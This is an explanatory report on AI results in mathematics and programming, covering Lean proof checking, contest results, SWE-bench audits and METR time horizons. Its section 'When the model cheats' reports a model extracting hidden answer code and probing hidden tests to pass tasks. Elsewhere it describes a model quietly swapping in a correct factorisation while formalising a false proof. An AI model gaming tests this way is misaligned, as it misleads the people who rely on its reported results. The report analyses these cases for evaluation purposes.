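There are small signs that models can go beyond the question they are asked. In its announcement, Anthropic describes the summer result on the zeta function as an unintended by-product of asking for something else. But finding a related result while pursuing a famous goal is much less than creating a new field. The unit distance construction may turn out to be more important in this respect because its technique has already been used elsewhere, although people, not the model, saw where else it could be useful.

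Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, expects large collaborations in which people keep the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work, according to Willison (2026). It already looks doubtful that people will keep the creative parts of proofs, since Alpöge credits Claude with some of the key ideas. It is more plausible that they will keep deciding what to study. It may take years to see whether a new concept is useful, so the lack of famous AI-made concepts is weak evidence that models can't produce them.

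### Which human standard have the systems met?

AI systems have met the hardest of the four standards on particular problems, solving what the whole mathematics profession had failed to solve. The clearest cases are the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures, because both had been open for about 80 years or more and mathematicians accept the counterexamples. The Riemann hypothesis result is a greater achievement, but a mathematician and a model achieved it together.

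AI systems now also beat professional mathematicians at proving many statements in the mathematicians' own fields. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a probability theorist and Fields medallist, found 16 problems from his area among OpenAI's October results, and Richard Borcherds, another Fields medallist, says AI is already better than him at almost everything he does, Mint reports. Most people could not attempt these problems.

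Whether AI systems beat the best individual mathematicians depends on the task. Elkies and his colleagues currently hold the elliptic curve record, and no one has compared leading mathematicians and models on the same open problems with the same time and tools. Astra solved 3% of Bloom's 68 problems, so models are still likely to fail on a hard open problem. But a mathematician working alone would probably also solve very few of them in 72 hours each, so the result doesn't show that people are better.

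## How are machine proofs checked, and what does checking leave undone?

No one could realistically read all 17 million lines of the Riemann hypothesis proof, but there is very good reason to believe it because several independent programs have checked every step. Such checking can be more reliable than human refereeing. However, it doesn't show that a paper published alongside the code is correct, or explain why the theorem is true.

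### How Lean works

Leonardo de Moura developed Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. Mathematicians have since built a shared library for it, called Mathlib, so that they can reuse each other's definitions, theorems and proofs. Lean relies on a link between mathematics and programming known as the Curry–Howard correspondence, as The Indian Express explains. In programming, a type specifies what a program takes in and gives back. In Lean, a mathematical statement is also a type, and a proof is a program of that type. The following three lines define even numbers and prove that the sum of two even numbers is even:

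```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k
theorem even_add (a b : Nat) : IsEven a → IsEven b → IsEven (a + b) :=
  fun ⟨j, hj⟩ ⟨k, hk⟩ => ⟨j + k, by omega⟩
```

The first line defines n as even if n = 2k for some whole number k. The second line is the statement, which requires the program to return evidence that a + b is even when given evidence that a and b are even. The third line is the program, which takes a number j with a = 2j and a number k with b = 2k, and returns j + k. A routine called omega, which handles simple arithmetic, then proves that a + b = 2(j + k).

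A proof from omega, or from an AI model that writes Lean code, has to expand into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. The kernel rejects the proof if any step is wrong, so nobody has to trust omega or the model.

The kernel can't tell whether a definition is the intended one, though. Suppose someone forgets the 2 in the first line:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = k
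```

Every number equals some k, namely itself, so every number is now "even", and Lean would accept a proof that 7 is even. Lean still accepts the other two lines unchanged. The theorem has the same name and a valid proof, but it is trivial.

Similar mistakes occur in practice. González (2025) announced in *MENTA v6* a finished Lean proof about a condition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Another user then quoted a comment in the code that labelled the zeta function a stub, or placeholder, and a theorem about a placeholder proves nothing about the real zeta function.

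Anyone relying on a Lean proof therefore needs to know whether the code compiles (Lean processes it without errors), whether the formal statement and its definitions match what mathematicians mean, what the proof assumes, and whether a bug in the checker could let a false proof through.

A proof can pass Lean's check and still rest on unproved assumptions, because Lean lets users add axioms, which it accepts without proof. Someone could declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes two other shortcuts. The command "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and "native_decide" hands part of the checking to Lean's compiler, so people have to trust more code. Lean can list every axiom behind a theorem, so extra assumptions are easy to find if someone looks.

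### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 20 months. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compiled every file without an error and published a record of his checks, which HeadTopics describes. Dozens of other people built the library independently and obtained the same proof file, according to TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*.

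The formal statement was already in Mathlib, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it more than a year before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have written it to suit Alpöge's argument. It is Riemann's hypothesis in its usual form, except that it also excludes the point s = 1, where the zeta function is infinite but Lean still requires a value. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved this statement. Sutherland also tested whether the proof could establish other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This test is useful because a faulty definition would probably break the equivalence.

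The proof's main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports. One lets a mathematician pick an element from any non-empty collection, and the other two concern when statements or objects count as equal. Mathlib uses all three routinely, so the proof assumes nothing unusual.

Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, warned in The Indian Express that a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, could let invalid reasoning through. To reduce this risk, Sutherland also used checkers that other people had written independently. One, nanoda, accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes. A third, lean4lean, accepted every file, although five needed a second run with a higher step limit.

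According to the joint statement quoted by Mint (2026), con-leche and a similar program called con-ron come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. Something has to check those proofs too, so some trust is still necessary. But for the Riemann proof to be wrong, several programs written in different languages would all have to miss the error. The verifiers ran these checks on an exported copy of the proof so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

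The Lean and Mathlib communities issued that statement on 21 November, certifying that "both the statement and the proof" of the hypothesis are correct. On 22 November, Sutherland was still rechecking the full export with Lean's official kernel, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026). The kernel had already accepted all the files separately, so the full check was unlikely to fail. Techno-Science (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors either.

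The joint statement covers the original hypothesis. Sutherland's checks also cover the generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, which are like the zeta function except that the terms in the sum have weights that repeat in a fixed pattern. The checks don't cover the broader families of functions for which mathematicians expect a similar result.

Long proofs rarely get such thorough scrutiny. Referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* spent years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, and could not certify all of it. Hales then turned to computer checking. Formalising the proof took about 20 years of human work and around 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had formalised a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

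### When the code and the paper differ

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result as a 166-page paper and as Lean code. An AI model produced the code in 17 hours, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares parts of the two versions and finds that they contain different arguments.

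One difference is in a lemma about reversing a kind of derivative on a repeating two-dimensional pattern. The paper claims to control the result and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it needs m + 5.

Both arguments break the input into waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers k. With bounds on m + 4 derivatives, the waves shrink at least as fast as |k|^−(m+4). Reversing the derivative raises the exponent by one, and taking m derivatives of the result raises it by m, which leaves |k|^−3. This is enough because, in two dimensions, the sum over all waves is finite if the exponent is below −2. The Lean argument starts with one more derivative and ends with |k|^−4. Both arguments work on paper, but only this weaker lemma has a Lean proof.

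In another place, the code's bound on the effect of pressure differs from the paper's, and so does its proof. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code is no evidence that the paper's own argument is right, but they don't claim that the paper is wrong.

Lean can accept a model's translation of a proof even when the written proof is wrong. In one example, GPT-6 Astra was given a false proof of a simple, true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. Asked to turn this proof into Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. A model that revises its code until Lean accepts it can repair or replace an argument along the way. This helps someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true, but misleads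 someone who wants to check the written proof.

Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the discrepancy. According to Hindustan Times, the company explained that the models may have produced two distinct proofs. Hansen himself thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem. The existence of a singularity is therefore not seriously in doubt, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's stronger lemma still has to check it by hand.

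Such checks may become quicker. The researchers took two weeks to find the mismatch, but GPT-6 Astra identified the extra derivative in under four minutes when they asked it about this particular lemma. They also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder than any problem a computer can solve, but that claim is about all possible texts and doesn't show that an ordinary paper can't be translated faithfully.

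Many of OpenAI's results have no Lean code. The day after releasing 722 manuscripts in October, the company withdrew three because a sign error in one invalidated an argument and a construction that the other two used. By then it had formalised the main results of 300 of the remaining 719, or 42%. Readers still depend on ordinary review for the rest.

### Disputes over what the theorem means

Even if the code matched the paper perfectly, people could still dispute whether the theorem is the one they wanted. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that OpenAI's proof seems eligible for the Clay prize only through a "controversial loophole". The loophole is probably that the official problem allows an external force to push the fluid. Many mathematicians are more interested in whether a fluid can develop a singularity on its own.

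The dispute over Yang–Mills was sharper, partly because OpenAI at first withheld the proof. It had a written proof by 9 September and finished the Lean code on 16 October, according to the announcement quoted in Peter Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026). It announced the result on 26 October but released neither the proof nor the code. It gave the 1,147-page manuscript to a committee of five physicists led by David Gross, who wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before publishing it. A group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI on releasing results called for immediate publication.

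Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that on 10 November the committee said it was satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean code. Its members had checked that the formal statement matched the problem, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. They released the manuscript later in November, after about a month of criticism.

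The committee defended the delay as a responsible check on an important claim. Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, replied in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that OpenAI had already publicised the claim, so the secrecy only stopped others from challenging it. He has the better argument, because the Lean code was ready before the announcement and outside experts could have begun checking it at once.

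Woit also disputes what OpenAI proved. Physicists can approximate Yang–Mills theory on a grid and then keep shrinking the spacing. A compactness argument shows that some sequence of these approximations approaches a limit, but it may establish little about that limit. Woit's *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* quotes Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten's official description of the problem, which excludes this kind of existence proof unless other techniques establish properties of the limit. Woit says OpenAI's proof is exactly the kind they exclude.

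The committee, which included Jaffe, judged that the proof settled the existence part of the problem, and Witten called it a "very important milestone". These opinions carry weight, but the proof could still fall short of the official requirements. Lean can't resolve the disagreement, because it is about which properties a theorem must include. Specialists can now decide by comparing the published statement with the official description.

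### Correct proofs that nobody understands

Even an undisputed proof may teach mathematicians little. On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists warned in an open letter that solving problems is only a means to conceptual understanding, as The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) reports. According to Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, they worried that AI companies rush to announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new ideas or credited earlier work.

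James Maynard of the University of Oxford, one of the signatories, said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University agreed that the proof "doesn't teach us much" as it stands, but thought it could advance the field after serious rewriting. IBTimes Australia reports that Maynard was "super excited" about the Riemann hypothesis, though he found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI.

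Terence Tao has a broader worry that solving problems too quickly may prevent people from finding other ideas. In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, he compared open problems to lighthouses, which guide exploration but are not its destination, and argued that failed attempts and partial progress can be more valuable than the solution. Whether ideas are lost depends on whether mathematicians keep looking for other proofs after a problem is solved, and fewer may bother once the fame and prizes have gone.

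A correct proof is useful even before anyone understands it. RMF24's *Czy AI pomogła rozwiązać jedną z największych zagadek matematyki?* reports James McKee of Royal Holloway, University of London, as saying that many results that depended on the generalised Riemann hypothesis now become theorems. This applies immediately to results that need only the version for Dirichlet L-functions. For example, Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers is guaranteed to be both fast and correct if that version holds.

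There are also reasons to expect shorter explanations. The length of Lean code is a poor guide to the length of an argument that people could follow. Claude's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. Andrew Wiles's main paper on the theorem has just over 100 pages, though he relied on a large body of earlier work. Much of the Riemann code may likewise be routine detail and background that Mathlib lacked. Mathematicians have already shortened the AI-generated argument about unit distances, although it was far easier to read from the start.

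Rubinstein has published a draft explanation of the methods used in the Riemann hypothesis proof, and Alpöge intends to study the proof further and present its ideas. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, so specialists at least have a familiar starting point. Within hours of the Lean code's release, other groups were using AI to write explanations of it.

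Bastounis and colleagues warn that a translation from Lean back into English can be unfaithful too. This matters less if the purpose is to understand the theorem, because an explanation that people can follow and verify is valuable even if it differs from the code. But an explanation that only looks convincing could mislead readers who assume Lean has checked it.

The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historic but said that the prize rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that understanding the proof would take time. Under those rules, passing Lean's check isn't enough to win the prize.

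## Do models beat programmers in contests and on coding benchmarks?

AI systems now beat the best human programmers in contests, where both sides work on the same new problems under a time limit. They also score very highly on benchmarks of real software bugs. Those scores are weaker evidence of how AI compares with people, because hardly any of the benchmarks tested people and two of the best known contain many faulty tasks.

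### What a programming contest tests

Most contests set short, exactly stated problems and run each submitted program on hidden test data. The program has to give the right answers within a few seconds, so an obvious method is often too slow. Suppose a program must decide whether any two of 200,000 numbers add up to a given total. Checking every pair takes about 20 billion steps, or 20 seconds on a computer that does a billion steps a second. A better program goes through the list once and, for each number x, checks whether the total minus x appeared earlier. This takes about 200,000 look-ups, which a computer can do in a small fraction of a second. Problems in an international final need ideas that are much harder to find.

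A heuristic contest sets a problem with no known best answer, such as planning routes for a fleet of vans, and ranks programs by how good their solutions are. Contestants keep improving their programs for hours or days.

The table lists the main contests since 2025 in which an AI system faced the same problems as human finalists.

| Contest | AI system's result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|
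| AtCoder heuristic final, 2025 | OpenAI: second place, 1.65 trillion points | 1.81 trillion points |
| International Olympiad in Informatics, 2025 | OpenAI: behind five contestants | First place |
| ICPC World Finals, 2025 | OpenAI: 12 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 |
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2026 | OpenAI: first place | Second place |
| AtCoder algorithm final, 2026 | OpenAI: 5 of 5 problems, 8,300 points | 4,300 points |
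| International Olympiad in Informatics, 2026 | Nvidia: 535.4 of 600 points | 498.27 points |

### University teams

In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university students compete in teams of three. At the finals on 4 September 2025, 139 teams had five hours to solve 12 problems, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Google reasoning models achieve gold-level scores in ICPC coding contest* (2025).

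OpenAI's system had the same five hours as the students and received the problems as the same PDF files. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition show enterprise AI*, the contest's judging system marked OpenAI's programs alongside the students'. OpenAI's first answer was correct on 11 problems, and it solved the hardest on its ninth attempt.

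In OpenAI's system, GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit, according to the announcement quoted in Willison (2025). OpenAI said that it had not trained either model for the contest and had used no specially built harness. The perfect score belongs to the combined system, since GPT-5's 11 correct solutions would only have equalled the best team's total.

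Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think competed remotely, starting ten minutes after the students, and solved ten problems. Teams that solve the same number of problems are ranked by combined time, and Google DeepMind (2025) reports that Gemini's 677 minutes would have placed it second.

This contest has no newer result. The organisers had scheduled the 2026 finals in Dubai for November, but ICPC now lists them for 4 to 9 April 2027.

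### School pupils

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the equivalent contest for school pupils. OpenAI's system narrowly missed a bronze medal in 2024. A year later it finished ahead of all but five of the 330 contestants, with the same time limit and cap of 50 submissions, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025) reports.

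In August 2026 a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models outscored every contestant at the International Olympiad in Informatics. Ginsburg (2026) reports in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* that it scored 535.4 points under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. The threshold for a gold medal was 361.12. The best of nearly 400 contestants, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, which Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) also reports.

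The AI score is the developers' own claim. It is still good evidence, because they ran the system during the Olympiad, when nobody could have trained it on the problems. But they built the system specially for this contest, so the score doesn't show that an ordinary coding assistant would do as well.

Earlier tests on the 2025 problems show how much such a score can depend on the harness. Training on contest problems raised a small Nemotron model's score from 130 points to 291, a gain of 161. The developers then added a procedure called GenCorrect, which writes many different solutions, evaluates them and revises them. This raised the score by another 177 points to 468, above that year's gold threshold of 438.3. Ginsburg doesn't list computing power among the shared limits, so a system can try many more ideas in five hours than a pupil can.

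General-purpose models may no longer need special training for programming contests. Vals AI, an independent testing company, reports in *IOI* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both scored 100% on its set of Olympiad problems in October, for about $5 to $7 per test. However, past Olympiad problems are public, so the models may have trained on them, which isn't possible with the new problems in a live contest.

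### The best contest programmers

The AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan have stronger human competitors, because entry isn't limited to students. Each division has 12 finalists, who are among the best in the world.

In the 2025 heuristic final, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, beat OpenAI's model after ten hours. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* reports that his score was about 9.5% higher. OpenAI's models weren't yet good enough to enter the algorithm division.

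Soon afterwards, an AI won a large heuristic contest for the first time. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, reports that its agent finished ahead of 804 people in one of AtCoder's regular contests. The agent used several companies' models and $1,300 of computing. The contest was open, so most of the people it beat were well below the standard of the World Tour finalists.

In 2026 OpenAI entered and won both divisions of the finals. The heuristic contest had one problem and lasted two days, with no submissions allowed overnight. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), the final ranking used new test data, so a program tuned too closely to the visible scores would have done badly. The organisers had also picked a problem meant to favour people, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Psyho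 guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score, but stressed that this was hard to predict.

The algorithm contest was closer for the first few hours. OpenAI's system quickly solved three of the five problems. After two hours it was stuck on the other two, and no person had solved more than one problem. It solved the fourth after about three hours and the last one near the end. No human finalist solved two of the five. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) quotes Borys Minaiev, who works on OpenAI's models, as saying that the system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness and no internet access. He thought OpenAI could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

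OpenAI sponsored the event, but that matters less because the scores came from running programs automatically on test data rather than from judges' opinions. AtCoder also announced the match in advance, so OpenAI could not have hidden a defeat, and its loss in 2025 was public.

Understanding AI concludes that this was probably the last time people had a realistic chance of winning a programming contest against the top models. That seems right for contests of this kind. We don't know how the finalists would compare with a system with a fixed, modest computing budget, but the Vals AI costs suggest that even a small budget is now enough to run a very strong contestant.

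### What contests leave out

A contest problem includes all the information the programmer needs, with the input and output defined exactly, and an automatic judge checks within minutes whether a program works. An engineer often starts with a vague complaint from a customer and has to find out what the customer wants, with no automatic judge to detect a misunderstanding.

Contest programs are also short. Psyho says AtCoder's algorithm problems take a lot of thought but relatively little code. Contestants don't have to fit their programs into a million lines of other people's code, keep them secure or change them two years later. OpenAI's system solved the hardest ICPC problem on its ninth submission. The eight failed attempts only lost it time, but eight faulty releases of a payment system would do serious damage.

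Contest results are therefore strong evidence that AI systems are better than people at designing efficient algorithms for well-defined problems. Most programmers rarely have to do this, and many who are very good at their jobs would do badly in these contests.

### How SWE-bench scores a model

SWE-bench is closer to ordinary work. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced it in 2023 with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source projects written in the programming language Python. Each task is based on a change that the project's maintainers had already accepted. The test has four steps:

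1. The model receives a real bug report or request, together with the project's repository (its full collection of code) as it was before the change.
2. The model edits the code without seeing the tests that will judge it.
3. A program runs two groups of tests. Those in the first group failed before the human change and passed after it. Those in the second group passed both before and after.
4. The task counts as solved only if the model's code passes every test in both groups.

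Suppose an online shop's software crashes when a customer's basket is empty. The first group of tests would check that an empty basket now has a total of zero. The second would check that the software still adds up full baskets and applies discounts correctly. A model that set every total to zero would pass the first group but fail the second.

The tests check behaviour, so a model can solve a task with code quite unlike the human version. They don't check whether the code is clear or whether the maintainers would accept it.

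In 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks in the original SWE-bench. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software developers had screened for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 33% of them when the set was released, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 81% in November 2025. Scores came close to saturation in 2026.

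These figures aren't directly comparable, and the improvement, though enormous, isn't all due to better models. Verified leaves out many of the tasks that were unclear or impossible, which raises scores. The software around the model also changed. In 2023 a search program picked files for the model, which then wrote its change in one go. Later systems could explore the repository, run the code and correct their mistakes.

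### What the audits found

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 Verified tasks and found that at least 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned. In the shop example, the human engineer might have written a new function called "safe_total" that the test calls by name. A model that fixed the crash but chose another name would fail. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

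OpenAI audited only tasks that models often failed, and faulty tests are a common reason for failure, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the 500. If all of them rejected every correct solution and the other 418 were sound, correct solutions could score at most 83.6%.

OpenAI also found that some of the problems were in models' training data. A model that has memorised the human solution may therefore use the arbitrary name that a faulty test requires, and pass where an equally good engineer would fail.

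OpenAI stopped treating Verified as a useful measure and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark from Scale AI with longer and more varied tasks. When Pro came out in September 2025, the best models solved about 23% of its public tasks. Scores on the 731 public tasks had reached 80.3% by July 2026, when OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken.

If 30% of the 731 tasks are broken, about 219 are broken and 512 are sound. If every broken task rejected all correct code, a model could legitimately score at most 70%. A score of 80.3% means that the model passed about 587 tasks, so even if it solved every sound one, it must also have passed at least 75 broken ones, about a third of them.

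The explanation is that a broken task isn't always impossible to pass:

- A test may demand an unstated detail that a model can guess from the rest of the project. If every other function in the shop's software that handles an empty basket starts with "safe_", then "safe_total" is a reasonable guess.
- A test may reject only some correct solutions. If each broken task rejected half of them, a perfect engineer would score about 85% on average (70% plus half of 30%).
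- A model may have seen the human solution in training.
- A test may be too lenient and accept code that doesn't fix the problem. A fault of this kind raises scores.

Guessing a project's conventions is a useful skill, but remembering the answer or passing a weak test with a faulty solution is not. It is unclear how much each contributed to the score of 80.3%, so the score could overstate or understate what the model can do. For the same reason, a lead of two or three points on Pro is poor evidence that one model is better than another.

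OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in which ones people trust. But it published its criticism of Verified when its own models were among the top scorers, and it later criticised the replacement it had recommended. Anyone can also inspect the public tasks and tests.

### Terminal-Bench and who runs the test

Terminal-Bench, from researchers at Stanford University and the Laude Institute, covers more of a programmer's work than fixing bugs. It gives a model a command line, where the model types instructions to a computer and reads the output. The tasks include building old software, configuring a server and training a small model. Automatic tests then check the state of the computer, so the model can use any method that works.

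Scores also depend on who chooses the harness. A developer reporting on its own model can choose the harness and settings that suit it best. Independent testers usually run every model under the same conditions, which is fairer but may underrate a model that works better with its own tools. A ranking that mixes both kinds of score may favour the company that put the most effort into its harness.

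Terminal-Bench has reached version 4.0, and a model's score on an earlier version is weak evidence of how it would perform on a later one with different tasks.

### Which benchmarks have a human baseline?

Contests have by far the best human baselines, since hundreds of motivated people attempt the same problems under known rules. SWE-bench and its Verified and Pro versions have no human baseline. People had already completed every task, so in a sense the human score is 100%, just as mathematicians were bound to score ten out of ten in First Proof. But those people often knew the project well and had no fixed time limit, and in many cases they also wrote the tests.

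For Verified, developers estimated how long each task would take someone who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. They estimated that about nine in ten would take less than an hour. This suggests that the tasks are fairly small, but nobody timed engineers on the full set or measured how many would fail. Terminal-Bench has a reference solution for each task, which proves only that the task is possible. The research organisation METR is an exception because it timed skilled people on many of the tasks behind its time horizons.

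A proper human baseline for SWE-bench would give experienced engineers the same bug reports and code, hide the tests and set a time limit. The engineers would also fail tasks whose tests require a function name they weren't given. If they scored 65%, a model that scored 80% would have a clear lead on the benchmark, but the faulty tests would make it hard to tell how much of that lead came from better programming.

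## Do models do a software engineer's job better than an engineer?

The best models can often complete self-contained programming tasks with clear instructions that would take a skilled person many hours, and they usually finish faster. But an engineer's job also includes working out what a customer needs, fitting new code into old and keeping the software running. No study has shown that a model does all of this better than an engineer.

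### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The paper defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs for it, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

METR's suite had 228 tasks for most of 2026, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and a task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times (for times of one hour and four hours, this is two hours). The model then attempts each task six times, and a program marks the results. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success p from the human time t. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in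 *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the log odds of success. More capable models have a higher α, and β is how much the log odds fall each time the task doubles in length. The log odds are zero when p is 50%, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β).

For example, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80% on METR's original, smaller suite. The log odds of success are log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, at 27 minutes and 0 at 289 minutes, which is 3.42 doublings longer. So β, the drop in log odds per doubling of task length, is 1.39/3.42, or about 0.41. An eight-hour task is 0.73 of a doubling longer than 289 minutes, so its log odds are about −0.30 and the model's chance of success is about 43%.

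This curve is shallow, so Opus 4.5 had nearly the same chance of success on an eight-hour task as on a five-hour one. But by the same formula, it would reach 90% reliability only on tasks of about seven minutes. A 50% success rate is poor for an employee, and whether it is good enough for a model depends on how easily someone can detect the failures.

The curve also averages over very different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

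### Who the model is competing with

The people METR times have about five years of relevant experience on average but have never seen the task before. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. An engineer who has worked on a project for years might finish the same task much sooner, so a horizon of eight hours doesn't mean that a model can do what an experienced member of the team does in a day.

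The times also come only from people who succeeded, and METR doesn't compare the model's success rate with people's. A 50% horizon of eight hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take those people about eight hours. It doesn't show that the model does better than people on those tasks.

METR has no reliable human times for some tasks, so it uses an expert's estimate of their length. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of lengths that are estimated at 29%. The estimates are concentrated among the longer tasks. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the suite has 66 software actions that take less than a minute and 162 longer tasks, and only 96 of the longer tasks have measured times. Estimates therefore supply about 41% of the lengths for the longer tasks, which matter most for current models.

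### The latest figures

Kwa and colleagues estimated that leading models such as OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025, and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) found the same long-run rate when it enlarged the task suite in January. Most recently, the horizon has doubled faster, around every four months.

But equal proportional increases in time horizon don't always mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for them than two-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This mostly affects the early part of the trend, since the best models passed 30 minutes some time ago.

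In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an estimate of 16 hours or more. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the suite has few tasks that long. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, the 50% point lies near or beyond their length, and the result on one or two tasks can move the estimate by many hours.

METR published a new set of tests on 20 November, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that need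 judgement than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. METR specialises in designing such tests, so this is a demanding standard. The result would be easier to interpret if the same staff had also rated human engineers' designs without knowing who wrote them.

### When the model cheats

Estimates of long horizons can be uncertain, as the one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows. METR (2026) reported in June that Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. It also used intermediate submissions to learn what a hidden set of tests contained.

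| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because excluding the cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

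Cheating clearly shouldn't count as success if the question is whether a model can do the work, because copying a hidden answer doesn't show that it can. But counting it as failure may underrate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks without cheating if the shortcut had been closed. The wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats. METR considered none of the three figures robust, and concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

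For an employer, a model's cheating matters as much as its time horizon. If a model makes the tests pass without fixing the problem, someone has to catch that, and the checking takes up some of the time the model saved.

### Code that passes the tests

Code that passes automatic tests without cheating can still fall short of what a project needs. METR asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, to review AI-written code that had passed the tests in SWE-bench. The benchmark counts all of this code as finished, but the maintainers would have rejected about half of it, for reasons such as poor quality or ignoring the project's conventions. The rejected code wasn't necessarily useless, since maintainers also send back plenty of code by human engineers, who then revise it.

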